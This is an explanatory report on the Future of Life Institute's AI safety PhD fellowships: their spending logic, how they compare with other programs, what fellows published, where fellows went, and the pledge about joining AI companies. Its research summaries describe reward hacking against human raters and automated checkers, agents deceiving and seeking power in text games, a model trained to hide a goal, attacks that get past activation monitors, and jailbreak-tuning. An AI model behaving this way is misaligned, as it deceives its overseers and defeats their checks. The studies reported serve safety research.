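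- Influence: *c* × (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 − 0.25 × existing influence

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, so the research stock takes time to build. Spreading a fixed sum evenly over two years instead of spending it in one produces about 1.6 times as much research, ignoring decay. Influence decays much faster than research, losing half its value in under three years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, so the factor *c* falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

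The model combines the two stocks into one measure of preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For each future year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well at that level of preparedness. It discounts the result by 2 percent for each year of delay, to allow for other catastrophes, and adds up the results for all years. The best spending schedule is the one with the highest total.

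The table gives the share of its money that the funder should spend per year, on average, between 2022 and 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer aren't fully consistent about the hard cases, and elsewhere put the figure for 2050 as high as 9 percent. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent a year. The best schedule did 39 percent better than a steady 4 percent, split equally between research and influence, with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but less than 2 percent better with a 2050 median and high difficulty. Faster spending also did better in a second model, which treats money and other growing resources as a single stock.

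The recommended spending rate rises if other catastrophes are more likely or if extra spending loses less of its effect. It falls if the funder's money grows more slowly, but stays above what funders were spending. A funder with a tenth of the money should save more at first, because it needs a larger sum to reach the steep part of the curve. A clear warning shortly before AGI also raises the rate, though one might expect the funder to save its money for the emergency. A one-year warning, with a fifth of the money available for last-minute work, improved the outcome by 56 percent.

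Cook and Corlouer also asked when a funder who expects AGI soon should still save in case it arrives later. In their model, saving is only occasionally the best choice. The chance of success has to be low in the near term but rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, and other catastrophes have to be unlikely. Influence must also either stay fairly cheap or not matter much. Paying for PhDs while expecting AGI within five years is a similar bet, except that the funder puts its money into people instead of investments.

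The exact percentages deserve little weight. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. The starting sum came from an estimate of $32.3 billion in funding connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good). That estimate included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out.

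Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* is that it handles research paid for by other people poorly. It also does not directly represent AI systems speeding up safety research. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked whether it counted against the whole model that the heaviest spending comes after the single most likely year for AGI. This can happen when the funder's money grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls.

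The main problem with applying the model to fellowships is that it has no training delay. In the model, money spent on research adds to the stock immediately, but a PhD student who starts in 2026 may not finish until 2031. Only the work students produce during training fits the equation as written. The model therefore supports spending FLI's endowment sooner, but it doesn't support spending it on five-year awards. The optimal spending rate is highest when the median date is 2030, which is also when a five-year delay does the most damage.

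### How other fellowships compare

Open Philanthropy's fellowship is the closest comparison. It set aside about $2.3 million over five years for ten students in 2020, or about $230,000 each. The eight students in the 2019 class cost more, at about $290,000 each. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* gives a total of about $1 million for four students, or about $250,000 each, but it profiles five people, which would lower the average to about $200,000. All these figures include tuition. Open Philanthropy paid students only through the fifth year of their PhD, so someone who joined after two years received three years of support.

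Open Philanthropy's fellowship had a broader intended payoff than FLI's. Fellows had to be interested in the long-term effects of AI, but Open Philanthropy let them decide which research would be most valuable. In 2021, it told applicants that it also welcomed students who already had funding and wanted to join for the community. FLI asks current PhD students to show that its money would make a difference to their safety research. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying partly for a network, and its grants probably changed less about what some students did during their degrees.

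The 2022 AI fellowship class is the last one Open Philanthropy lists, and the funder doesn't seem to have said publicly why it stopped. A lack of applicants is an unlikely reason, since 397 people applied for the 2021 class. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also closed applications for a two-year early-career program in September 2023, according to the funder's *The Century Fellowship*. Students could still ask it for money individually. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* lists graduate study and postdocs among the things it would consider funding, but doesn't describe this as a replacement for the AI fellowship.

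The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, offers PhD students a shorter commitment. It pays up to $40,000 a year in living costs for at most three years, and only while the student keeps working on cooperative AI. If a student already has a stipend, the foundation tops it up to that amount.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, runs a much shorter fellowship, lasting four months. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports that it pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month in computing. The weekly pay is about five times the stipend of an FLI PhD student.

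| Program | Length | Cost per person | Intended payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI technical PhD | Five years, extension possible | $210,000 to $250,000, plus tuition | A community of AI existential safety researchers |
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 class | Up to five years | About $230,000, including tuition | Research on AI's long-term effects, and a community |
| Cooperative AI Foundation PhD | Up to three years | Up to $120,000 in living costs | Research on cooperative AI |
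| Anthropic fellowship | Four months | About $127,000, nearly half of it computing | Publishable work by the end of the term |

Two Anthropic fellowships cost about as much as one five-year FLI award, excluding tuition. A funder can therefore choose between eight months of well-equipped research now and five years of a student's time, much of it spent learning. The short program is better for a funder who needs results within a year. It also suits people who can already do research, while a PhD program can take someone straight from a bachelor's degree.

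MATS, a research program based in Berkeley, places people with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months, and some stay on for another six months or more. The Future of Life Foundation, FLI's sister organization, ran a twelve-week fellowship in 2025 on AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. Both are short commitments, but their benefits may last as long as those of a PhD. Someone who takes a safety job after three months at MATS may stay in the field for decades, and would start almost five years earlier than after a full PhD.

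But short programs need experienced mentors. Anthropic's fellows work with its own research team, and many MATS mentors learned to do research during a PhD. A funder that paid only for short programs would rely on universities and other funders to train the next mentors.

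## What have fellows produced, and how soon?

Most of FLI's first class of fellows had their names on AI safety papers within a year of winning the award. The earliest papers came out so soon that the research must have started before FLI's money arrived, and FLI can rarely take full credit for the later ones.

### From award to first paper

FLI announced the class of 2022 that July, in the newsletter by Jones, and funding began in the fall. The table lists an early safety paper by each of the eight PhD students. The delays are upper limits because some fellows may have released shorter pieces earlier.

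| Fellow | Subject of the paper | Role | Released | Months after the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Casper | Attacks on AI systems that learn from rewards | Lead | September 2022 | 2 |
| Zhijing Jin | How language models judge exceptions to moral rules | Lead | October 2022 | 3 |
| Johannes Treutlein | Risks from models that only make predictions | Contributor | February 2023 | 7 |
| Erik Jones | Automatic searches for harmful outputs | Lead | March 2023 | 8 |
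| Alexander Pan | Harmful behavior in text games | Lead | April 2023 | 9 |
| Usman Anwar | Problems with training on human feedback | Contributor | July 2023 | 12 |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | Problems with training on human feedback | Contributor | July 2023 | 12 |
| Erik Jenner | Look-ahead in a chess network | Lead | June 2024 | 23 |

The median delay is about eight and a half months, but the fellowship contributed little or nothing to Jin's and Casper's papers. Jin presented hers at NeurIPS, an AI conference that closed submissions in May 2022, two months before FLI announced her award. Casper released his at about the time his funding began. Without those two papers, the median is ten and a half months. A machine learning paper often takes six months or more, so some of the papers from early 2023 probably also grew out of earlier work.

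Fellows took longer to lead a large project than to join one. Anwar and Chen were two of 25 contributors to the July 2023 paper. Anwar led a long survey of safety problems in language models in April 2024, and Jenner led the chess study that June. Anwar and Jenner each needed a little under two years to do this.

Later classes have had less time. Peter Park, a postdoc in the class of 2023, was lead author of an August 2023 survey of deception by AI systems. Luke Bailey, from the class of 2024, co-led a December 2024 paper on how attackers can get past monitors that check a language model's internal activity for signs of harm. Jenner and Casper were also authors, so the paper brought together fellows from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. FLI's events are meant to encourage such collaboration, though researchers in such a small field might well have met without them.

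FLI's list of results is a poor guide to what its fellows have produced and how soon. It includes 15 papers by technical PhD fellows, and 11 come from Jin's research group. Three are Casper's, including one with Anwar and Chen, and the last is a 2023 survey of AI alignment that Yawen Duan worked on. The other 12 PhD fellows have no results on the list, so it omits Jenner's chess study and Pan's work on text games. FLI has "No results to show yet" for the four postdocs, although Park's survey came out three years ago.

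Eight of the 11 papers from Jin's group date from 2025, and all eight have someone other than Jin as first author. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work. These papers are therefore partly an example of the slower kind of benefit, in which a fellow trains other researchers, and they appeared within three years of the award.

### Which papers did FLI pay for?

A fellow's name on a paper doesn't show that FLI funded the research. The acknowledgments are better evidence, but they are rarely conclusive. Those in Jenner's chess study list FLI, Open Philanthropy and the AI2050 program at Schmidt Futures, another philanthropic funder, but don't specify which of the six authors each funder supported. FLI probably contributed through Jenner's fellowship, since he led the project.

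Bailey's 2026 paper on forecasting the abilities of AI models acknowledges both a Stanford Graduate Fellowship and the Buterin Fellowship. Bailey is the only one of its nine authors on FLI's list of fellows.

In their 2023 paper, Casper, Anwar and Chen thank student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT but name no funding from FLI, though FLI lists the paper as a result of its fellowships. The acknowledgments may understate FLI's part, because three of the contributors were on FLI fellowships while they wrote the paper, and the stipend pays for a student's time whatever the student works on.

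### Training on human feedback

That paper is the best known on FLI's list. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, surveyed the main method that companies then used to make chatbots helpful and polite. The method has three steps:

1. A language model produces answers, and people rate them or choose the better of two.
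2. Developers train another model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. They adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings, usually with a penalty if it drifts too far from where it started.

The survey contains no new experiments. It sorts the known problems with each step into those that developers could fix by applying the method better and those that need another method. The fixable problems include raters who are tired, careless or unable to see everything they need to. In one earlier experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping on the screen.

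A more basic problem is that people can't reliably judge work that is too hard for them. In another experiment cited in the survey, people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. If people approve of answers that merely sound right, training will reward those answers, and better raters only delay the problem. Casper and colleagues therefore recommended using several independent safety measures and asked companies to disclose how they choose raters and test their reward models.

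Developers still use the method, but since late 2024 they have also trained models heavily on math and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer. A model can't fool a human rater on those tasks, but it can still score well by exploiting a flaw in the checker. The survey's examples come from the chatbots of 2023, and its authors expected later work to supersede some of their technical claims, but its account of what human approval can't measure has held up better.

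### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* whether a neural network can learn to consider future moves without being programmed to, or whether it relies on a huge collection of rules of thumb about the current position. Safety researchers care about the difference because a system that has learned to search for ways to reach a goal could pursue the wrong goal very competently.

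They studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. They switched off the search and used only the network, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They narrowed 900,000 chess puzzles to about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, because those were the most likely to require look-ahead.

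In their main test, they changed the board slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that a different move became best. They then copied the network's internal values for one square from the altered position into the original. If this changed the network's choice of move, that square had held information the network needed.

The square where the player would land on the following turn, after the opponent's reply, stood out. In one middle layer of the network, copying the values for that square had the same average effect as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square of the immediate move, no other square had a third of that effect on average.

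In another test, the researchers deleted a single number out of about 1.5 million that control how information passes between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. They also trained a simple program to predict the player's following move from the network's internal values. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a network with random settings.

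The three tests are strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult puzzles where it was most likely to appear. Jenner and colleagues didn't work out the full procedure inside the network or test whether the network compares several lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it does. He also found that the network handles information up to seven moves ahead, although how far varies a lot by position.

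In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the network's top-ranked move after each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the last layers had shifted toward cautious play and away from sacrifices, even when a sacrifice led to checkmate. When the researchers pushed the network's internal values away from caution, it played the winning move in 71.7 percent of these cases.

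Interpretability research meets FLI's definition if it helps predict catastrophic behavior. Jenner's study found a real mechanism, which other researchers confirmed and extended within about a year. But the later work shows that researchers could identify a mechanism correctly and still mispredict what the system does, so the study is an early step toward the analysis FLI wants and far from a usable safety check.

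### How AI agents behave in games

Two other projects tested how language models act when they have goals to pursue. One was the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and his colleagues released in April 2023. It has 134 text adventure games in which the player's choices shape the story, with labels for choices that involve deception, harm to others or seeking power. Agents trained to win points tended to behave worse, but the team could reduce the harm by instructing or steering them differently. The games let researchers test a concern that had been mostly theoretical, although behavior in a story may not carry over to real tasks.

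A year later Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, studied whether language models can share a limited resource. They built GovSim, a simulation platform with three scenarios. In the fishing scenario, five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk it over. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the lake is full, the five can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses. The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

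The researchers tested more than a dozen models, running each simulation five times. Most models wiped out the resource within the first month or two. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept it from running out for a full year in 8 of 15 runs, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 7. When a greedy newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate dropped from 53 percent to 33 percent. Agents that could talk to each other overused the resource less.

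Results improved a lot when the researchers added a prompt about what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea Piatti and colleagues took from a theory of moral reasoning called universalization. But the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also gives the agents the exact amount above which the stock will shrink, so some of the improvement may come from not having to calculate it.

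The models in the original study are now obsolete, but researchers still use the simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses it to study how agents govern themselves when a shared resource is running out. The paper cites an April 2026 paper by Jin and colleagues on whether elected leaders help agents cooperate.

A 2025 paper from Jin's group suggests that cooperation does not necessarily improve as models become more capable, contrary to what one might conclude from GovSim. Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a game in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared fund and can also pay to reward or punish others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often became free riders, while some older and simpler models cooperated well. Both studies used small artificial games, so neither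 shows how agents would behave with real money or power. But together they give safety researchers a reason to test cooperation separately from general ability.

### Forecasting what larger models can do

Bailey's 2026 paper, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues), is harder to classify. It is about predicting how well a large AI model will do on a test before anyone pays to train it. Developers usually train several small models and extrapolate from their scores. On a difficult test, all the small models may score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

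The solution was to make the test easier in small steps. A model might see the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first fifth, and so on. Alternatively, a stronger model could influence its choice of each word. Even weak models then begin to get answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly as they get more help. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation to the results:

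accuracy = *S*(*a* × log of computing power + *b* × amount of help + *c*)

Here *S* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers estimated from the small models. The full version also lets the curve level off before reaching 0 or 1. To predict a large model's score on the original test, they enter its computing power into the formula and set the amount of help to zero.

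The researchers used this method to predict a model's score on a set of school math problems. The model was trained with a thousand times as much computing power as the largest one in their sample. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9 percent, while the standard method was 13 points too low. Across several tests and model families, the new method reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

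Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous abilities. They also point out that developers could use them to choose better training methods. The experiments covered math and difficult academic questions, not dangerous abilities. A forecast of when models will be able to help someone make a weapon would easily fit FLI's definition of existential safety research. In its present form, the method is at least as useful to a company that wants a better model as it is to a safety team.

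### Do the listed results fit FLI's definition?

FLI doesn't list the scaling paper, but some of the 15 papers it does list raise a similar question. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Papers | Fit with FLI's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in safety training, and ways to attack or strengthen it | 6 | Good for most |
| Survey of AI alignment | 1 | Good |
| How language models work internally | 2 | Depends on whether the findings help predict dangerous behavior |
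| Cooperation among AI agents | 2 | Plausible |
| Moral judgment in language models | 1 | Plausible |
| Political bias, human rights and content moderation | 3 | Weak without a further plan |

The three papers in the last row are all from Jin's group. One is about whether language models lean toward democratic or authoritarian views, another is about when they endorse limits on human rights, and the third uses language technology to study how content moderation differs between countries. FLI's example of work that doesn't automatically count as existential safety research is preventing racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending. Measuring political bias in a chatbot seems very similar.

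One can still argue that the first two papers are relevant to existential safety. FLI counts more than human extinction as an existential catastrophe, so a dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would qualify. Researchers might begin studying that risk by checking whether widely used models favor authoritarian rule. The content moderation paper is harder to defend this way.

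FLI may not have checked each of these papers against its definition. It lists them under the heading "AI Safety Papers", a broader category than existential safety, together with the name of Jin's laboratory. The list also includes her moral judgment paper, which she submitted before FLI chose her. It looks more like a record of the group's publications than of work the fellowship paid for.

### Do academics relabel their work to win funding?

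FLI requires advisers to confirm their support for existential safety research, and some AI safety researchers distrust that promise. A professor who makes it gets a student whose tuition and stipend someone else pays, and so has a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research, or to promise freedom and later steer the student back to the laboratory's usual topics. The promise is easy to make, and a one-page annual progress report is unlikely to reveal that it was broken.

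The same critics worry that even honest advisers will push students toward conventional work. Professors want their students to publish well-received papers and get good jobs, and conference reviewers reward clear results on recognized problems. A student looking for a new approach to alignment may have nothing to publish for years, and would also struggle to write a technical specification of the research in advance, because the student would still be working out what the research should be.

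There is little sign that fellows in the first class relabeled other research as safety work. Casper wrote about possible weaknesses in AGI systems in 2020, two years before his award. The human feedback survey criticized the method that the leading AI companies were using and proposed an agenda for replacing or supplementing it. Jenner applied to work on aligning very powerful systems. Studying a chess network is an indirect way to do that, but the study addresses an old question in the field.

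Jin's case is mixed. Her group has studied how to break and repair the safeguards in language models, and it built GovSim. But its papers on human rights and content moderation continue her earlier interest in language technology for social good, and a skeptic could fairly call them existing work under a new name. The scaling paper is better evidence for the skeptic, since its introduction discusses its safety purpose only briefly and its experiments don't address it.

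The critics' worry that fellows do conventional work has more support. Nearly all the fellows' known papers report experiments or survey existing research, in a form that suits the main conferences. Exceptions include Caspar Oesterheld, who works on game theory and decision theory, and Nisan Stiennon, the first postdoc, who studied agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. The overall pattern could mean that advisers and reviewers discourage riskier ideas, or most applicants may just prefer experiments. Language models also became much easier to study after 2022, which drew researchers everywhere toward them.

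### What would fellows have done without the money?

These papers don't show what the fellowship changed, because FLI chose people it expected to do well and a strong record could reflect good selection alone. Many fellows also had other funding options. FLI shared five of the first eight awards with Open Philanthropy, and computer science departments often support the students they admit.

Comparing people who barely won a fellowship with people who barely missed it can separate the effect of money from the effect of selection. The two groups should be almost equally promising, so any later difference between them probably comes from the award. In 2011, economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made this comparison for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health, using applications from 1980 to 2000. Winning led to about one additional publication over the next five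 years, an increase of 20 percent.

That gain is useful but modest, so most of what the winners published would probably have appeared anyway. Many who just missed out presumably found other support. The figure may not apply to AI safety, where papers come out faster and there are fewer funders. It also counts publications on any subject. If FLI's money led someone to study AI safety instead of, say, image recognition, the effect could be large even if the number of papers stayed the same.

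The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship offers another possible comparison, because it gives some strong applicants an honorable mention but no money. Those applicants ranked below the winners to begin with, so comparing the two groups without adjusting for that difference would overstate the value of the award.

FLI could try something similar with the almost 100 people who applied in its first round, since its reviewers had to choose between them. With only nine winners, it couldn't detect a 20 percent difference in publications, because researchers' output varies far more than that. It could more easily check whether applicants who narrowly missed out went on to work on AI safety anyway. If most did, the fellowship probably had little effect on who entered the field.

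## Where do fellows go afterwards, and what does the pledge about company jobs change?

Four of the eight PhD students in FLI's first class went to work for AI companies. Two others became professors, one was still finishing his degree in April 2026, and the position of the eighth is unclear. FLI now asks new fellows to give away half their pay if they go to work for an AI company.

### Where the first two classes went

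The table gives the latest known position of each PhD fellow in the classes of 2022 and 2023. It includes Yawen Duan, whom FLI has listed under both 2023 and 2026.

| Fellow | Class | Latest known position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes Treutlein | 2022 | Anthropic | Since 2024 |
| Erik Jenner | 2022 | Google DeepMind | Since February 2025 |
| Erik Jones | 2022 | Anthropic | April 2025 |
| Alexander Pan | 2022 | xAI, while finishing his PhD at Berkeley | March 2026 |
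| Stephen Casper | 2022 | Assistant professor, Harvard Kennedy School | 2026 |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Assistant professor, University of Toronto | October 2026 |
| Usman Anwar | 2022 | Final-year PhD student, Cambridge | April 2026 |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | 2022 | Unclear | – |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2023 | Redwood Research, a nonprofit | Undated |
| Kayo Yin | 2023 | PhD student, Berkeley | June 2026 |
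| Yawen Duan | 2023 or 2026 | Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, and doctoral student at Oxford | Undated |

All four fellows at companies do safety work. Treutlein works on alignment stress-testing, looking for ways a company's own safety methods could fail, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*. Jenner is on the main Google DeepMind team working on existential risk from AI, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. Anthropic named Jones a member of its Safeguards Research Team, which studies how to detect misuse and stop people from getting around a model's safety training, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) also lists Anthropic as his employer. Pan says on his website that he works on safety at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and thanks FLI for supporting his PhD.

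None of the 11 is known to have a permanent government job. Casper came closest. He was a research resident at the British government's AI safety institute during his fellowship, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Stephen Casper* (2025).

The four postdocs are harder to trace. FLI lists a university for three of them, which may only be where they held the fellowship, and nothing for Ekdeep Singh Lubana. Nisan Stiennon isn't among the research fellows on the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page, but parts of that page are years out of date. FLI's profile page *Xin Cynthia Chen* still describes Chen as about to start her PhD. Counting her and the postdocs, five of these 15 fellows are unaccounted for.

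### Who finished the degree?

Two of the PhD fellows certainly finished their degrees. Casper was in his last semester at MIT in early 2026, according to a University of Maryland notice for one of his talks, and has since graduated, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. Oesterheld completed his PhD at Carnegie Mellon, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*. Jin almost certainly finished too, since universities rarely hire computer science professors without a doctorate.

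Treutlein probably left his PhD early. He was about to start at Berkeley when FLI chose him in 2022, and he was working at Anthropic by the end of 2024. Jenner also started in 2022 and moved to Google DeepMind two and a half years later, which would be a very short time to finish an American PhD. Jones is more likely to have finished, because Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones* says he was already a PhD student, while FLI calls the other two "incoming" in their profiles.

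These moves make the fellowship a shorter commitment than its terms suggest. At least six of the ten PhD fellows FLI now lists under 2022 and 2023 had finished or taken full-time jobs within about four years, and those who went to companies did so soonest.

All four fellows who joined AI companies studied at Berkeley, across the bay from Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The other four members of the class studied at MIT, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, and none is known to have joined an AI company. Eight people are too few to show that location made the difference. Students who already wanted to work at a company may also have been more likely to choose Berkeley.

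According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada went into industry in 2022, while 20 percent stayed in academia. BAIR (2026), Berkeley's AI research laboratory, mentions faculty and postdoctoral positions first among the destinations of its latest graduating class. The jobs taken by FLI's first class therefore look fairly ordinary, except that everyone whose work is known stayed in safety research or close to it.

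FLI can't claim all the credit for that. Treutlein had already attended MATS's summer program in 2022, where he worked with Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who later led their work on the paper about predictive models. He was also an Open Philanthropy fellow, according to FLI's page *Johannes Treutlein*. He would very likely have worked on AI safety without FLI.

### What the pledge says

FLI considers moving from a Buterin Fellowship to certain AI companies "a net negative for humanity", even if the fellow joins a safety team. Anyone who accepts the fellowship must confirm that they know FLI's view of these companies, and agree to donate half their pay if they join one within two years of completing the fellowship.

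The pledge covers companies that are racing to build AGI or artificial superintelligence and aren't pushing for strong binding regulation of AI. It lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI after the word "including", so other companies could count too. It doesn't specify who decides whether a company meets the test, or what happens if one of the five starts pushing for such regulation.

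The donation is half of pre-tax compensation every month, including any bonuses and stock options. The fellow and FLI must agree on the charity that receives it.

The two-year limit applies to when the fellow takes the job. The pledge sets no end date for the donations, so on a literal reading, someone who joined OpenAI after 18 months and stayed for ten years would donate half their pay for all ten years. FLI may have intended a milder commitment, but a careful applicant would want to ask.

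The pledge also doesn't clearly cover fellows who leave early. The two years run from "completing" the fellowship, and a student who quits in the third year to join Anthropic arguably never completes it. The wording is similarly unclear for someone like Pan, who took a job at xAI before finishing his PhD. FLI presumably wants to include such moves, since some of its first fellows joined these companies that way. FLI also doesn't explain in the text how it would check someone's pay or what it would do if a former fellow refused to donate.

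### Whom the pledge binds

FLI doesn't say when it introduced the pledge, but its postdoctoral page included it by 8 November 2025, while applications for the class of 2026 were open. The pledge therefore probably applies to Joie Zhang, Lisa Thiergart and Duan, the three technical PhD students FLI chose for that class. FLI chose no postdocs that year.

The class of 2025 may also have signed the pledge, but there is no evidence either way. FLI asks people who are awarded a fellowship to confirm the pledge, so it wouldn't apply to the first class unless FLI later asked those fellows to agree to it. Treutlein, Jenner and Jones had all started their company jobs by April 2025. The pledge also appears not to cover the US-China governance fellows, because it begins "if I accept a Buterin Fellowship" and theirs is a separate program.

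There is no public sign that anyone has donated under the pledge. The fellows it is known to bind may not finish until 2031, so it may not be tested for years. Since FLI isn't taking new applicants, the pledge may never bind more than a few people.

### What it would cost

Suppose a fellow finishes a PhD and joins a company's safeguards team, in a job like the one advertised in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards*. The fellow earns $300,000 a year in salary and $100,000 in stock. These figures are illustrative, but leading AI companies often pay researchers this much or more.

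The pledge would require donating $200,000 a year. Because American taxpayers can deduct most gifts to charity, the government would bear part of the cost. The table uses 2026 federal tax rates for a single person with no other deductions, and treats the stock as cash.

| | No donation | With the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Pay before tax | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Donation | $0 | $200,000 |
| Federal income and payroll taxes | about $122,000 | about $60,000 |
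| Left before state taxes | about $278,000 | about $140,000 |

The fellow would still have more after federal taxes than FLI's postdocs receive before tax. The pledge removes much of the financial incentive to take a company job but leaves enough to live on comfortably, even in San Francisco. A fellow who thinks a company is the best place to reduce risk could still afford to work there.

Employees of a private company often can't sell or transfer shares when they like, so a fellow might owe a donation in shares that the charity can't yet receive. A fellow in another country might also get less tax relief.

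One year's donation to the charity in this example is nearly as much as FLI pays a PhD student over five years, not counting tuition. If the pledge had applied to all four company fellows from the first class at these rates, they would be giving $800,000 a year, more than the stipends of all 17 technical PhD fellows would cost if they were all still studying.

### Does safety work at AI companies do more harm than good?

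FLI presents its claim about safety teams as an assessment and doesn't explain its reasoning alongside the pledge. The pledge also seems to have attracted little published comment, so the arguments on each side come mostly from a broader debate about whether people worried about AI should work for the companies building it.

FLI says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A safety researcher who owns stock in an AI company gets richer if the company does well and may lose money if a new law slows it down. That can make it harder to call for such a law or to tell the public that a product isn't safe. A company can also use stock to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, with their vested shares at stake. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

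The conflict of interest can start before anyone is hired, because a student who hopes to work at Anthropic may hesitate to criticize it in public. The pledge makes the job less lucrative, which reduces the temptation to stay quiet both during the PhD and after it.

But companies don't seem to mind researchers who find technical faults in their systems. Jones built automatic searches for harmful outputs before Anthropic hired him for a team that does similar work. The temptation is probably stronger on political questions, such as whether governments should stop companies from training more powerful models. The pledge reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the fellow keeps half the stock.

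The claim that safety teams help companies race is more contentious. The best example is training on human feedback, the method that Casper and his colleagues surveyed. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it in a 2017 paper to teach systems goals that are hard to write down. It later helped turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into AI. A contributor quoted in the online discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* listed this research among work that may have harmed the world. The Lightcone in that discussion is not FLI's sister foundation.

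Safeguards can have a similar effect. If a company won't release a model until it can block dangerous requests, a team that solves the problem makes the model safer, but also helps the company release it earlier and earn money to train the next one.

Even so, the human feedback example doesn't show that a fellow who joins a safety team today does net harm. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make language models follow instructions, and they might soon have found another way. Much of this research was also public, so it would have helped them wherever the researchers worked. The same is true of what FLI's fellows publish at universities. The scaling paper that Bailey worked on at Stanford could help a company train better models, and the pledge doesn't prevent that.

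A company that can't hire an FLI fellow will usually hire someone else, so the effect of the fellow's refusal also depends on how the two differ. If the replacement is nearly as good, the refusal neither slows the company much nor makes it much less safe. But if the replacement cares less about extreme risks, the refusal could make things worse.

### What can researchers do only inside a company?

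The main reply to FLI is that the companies have the most advanced models and the computing power to experiment on them. A safety method also has little effect until a developer adopts it. Anthropic's safeguards researchers work closely with the staff who build safety systems into its products, so they can apply a finding much sooner than a professor can.

Treutlein's work gives some idea of how much access to a model's internals and training data helps researchers. He was a lead author of a March 2025 Anthropic paper on finding hidden goals in language models. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Three teams could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden goal.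 The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and didn't find the goal.

The experiment shows that access helps, but outsiders can have access too. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone with enough computing power can study and alter it. TamperBench, a February 2026 project that Jin worked on, tested 21 such models against nine kinds of attack, according to the research nonprofit FAR.AI's page *Zhijing Jin*. The most damaging was generally "jailbreak-tuning", which combines extra training with tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Outsiders are well placed to do this research because the danger comes from what people can do to a model after its release.

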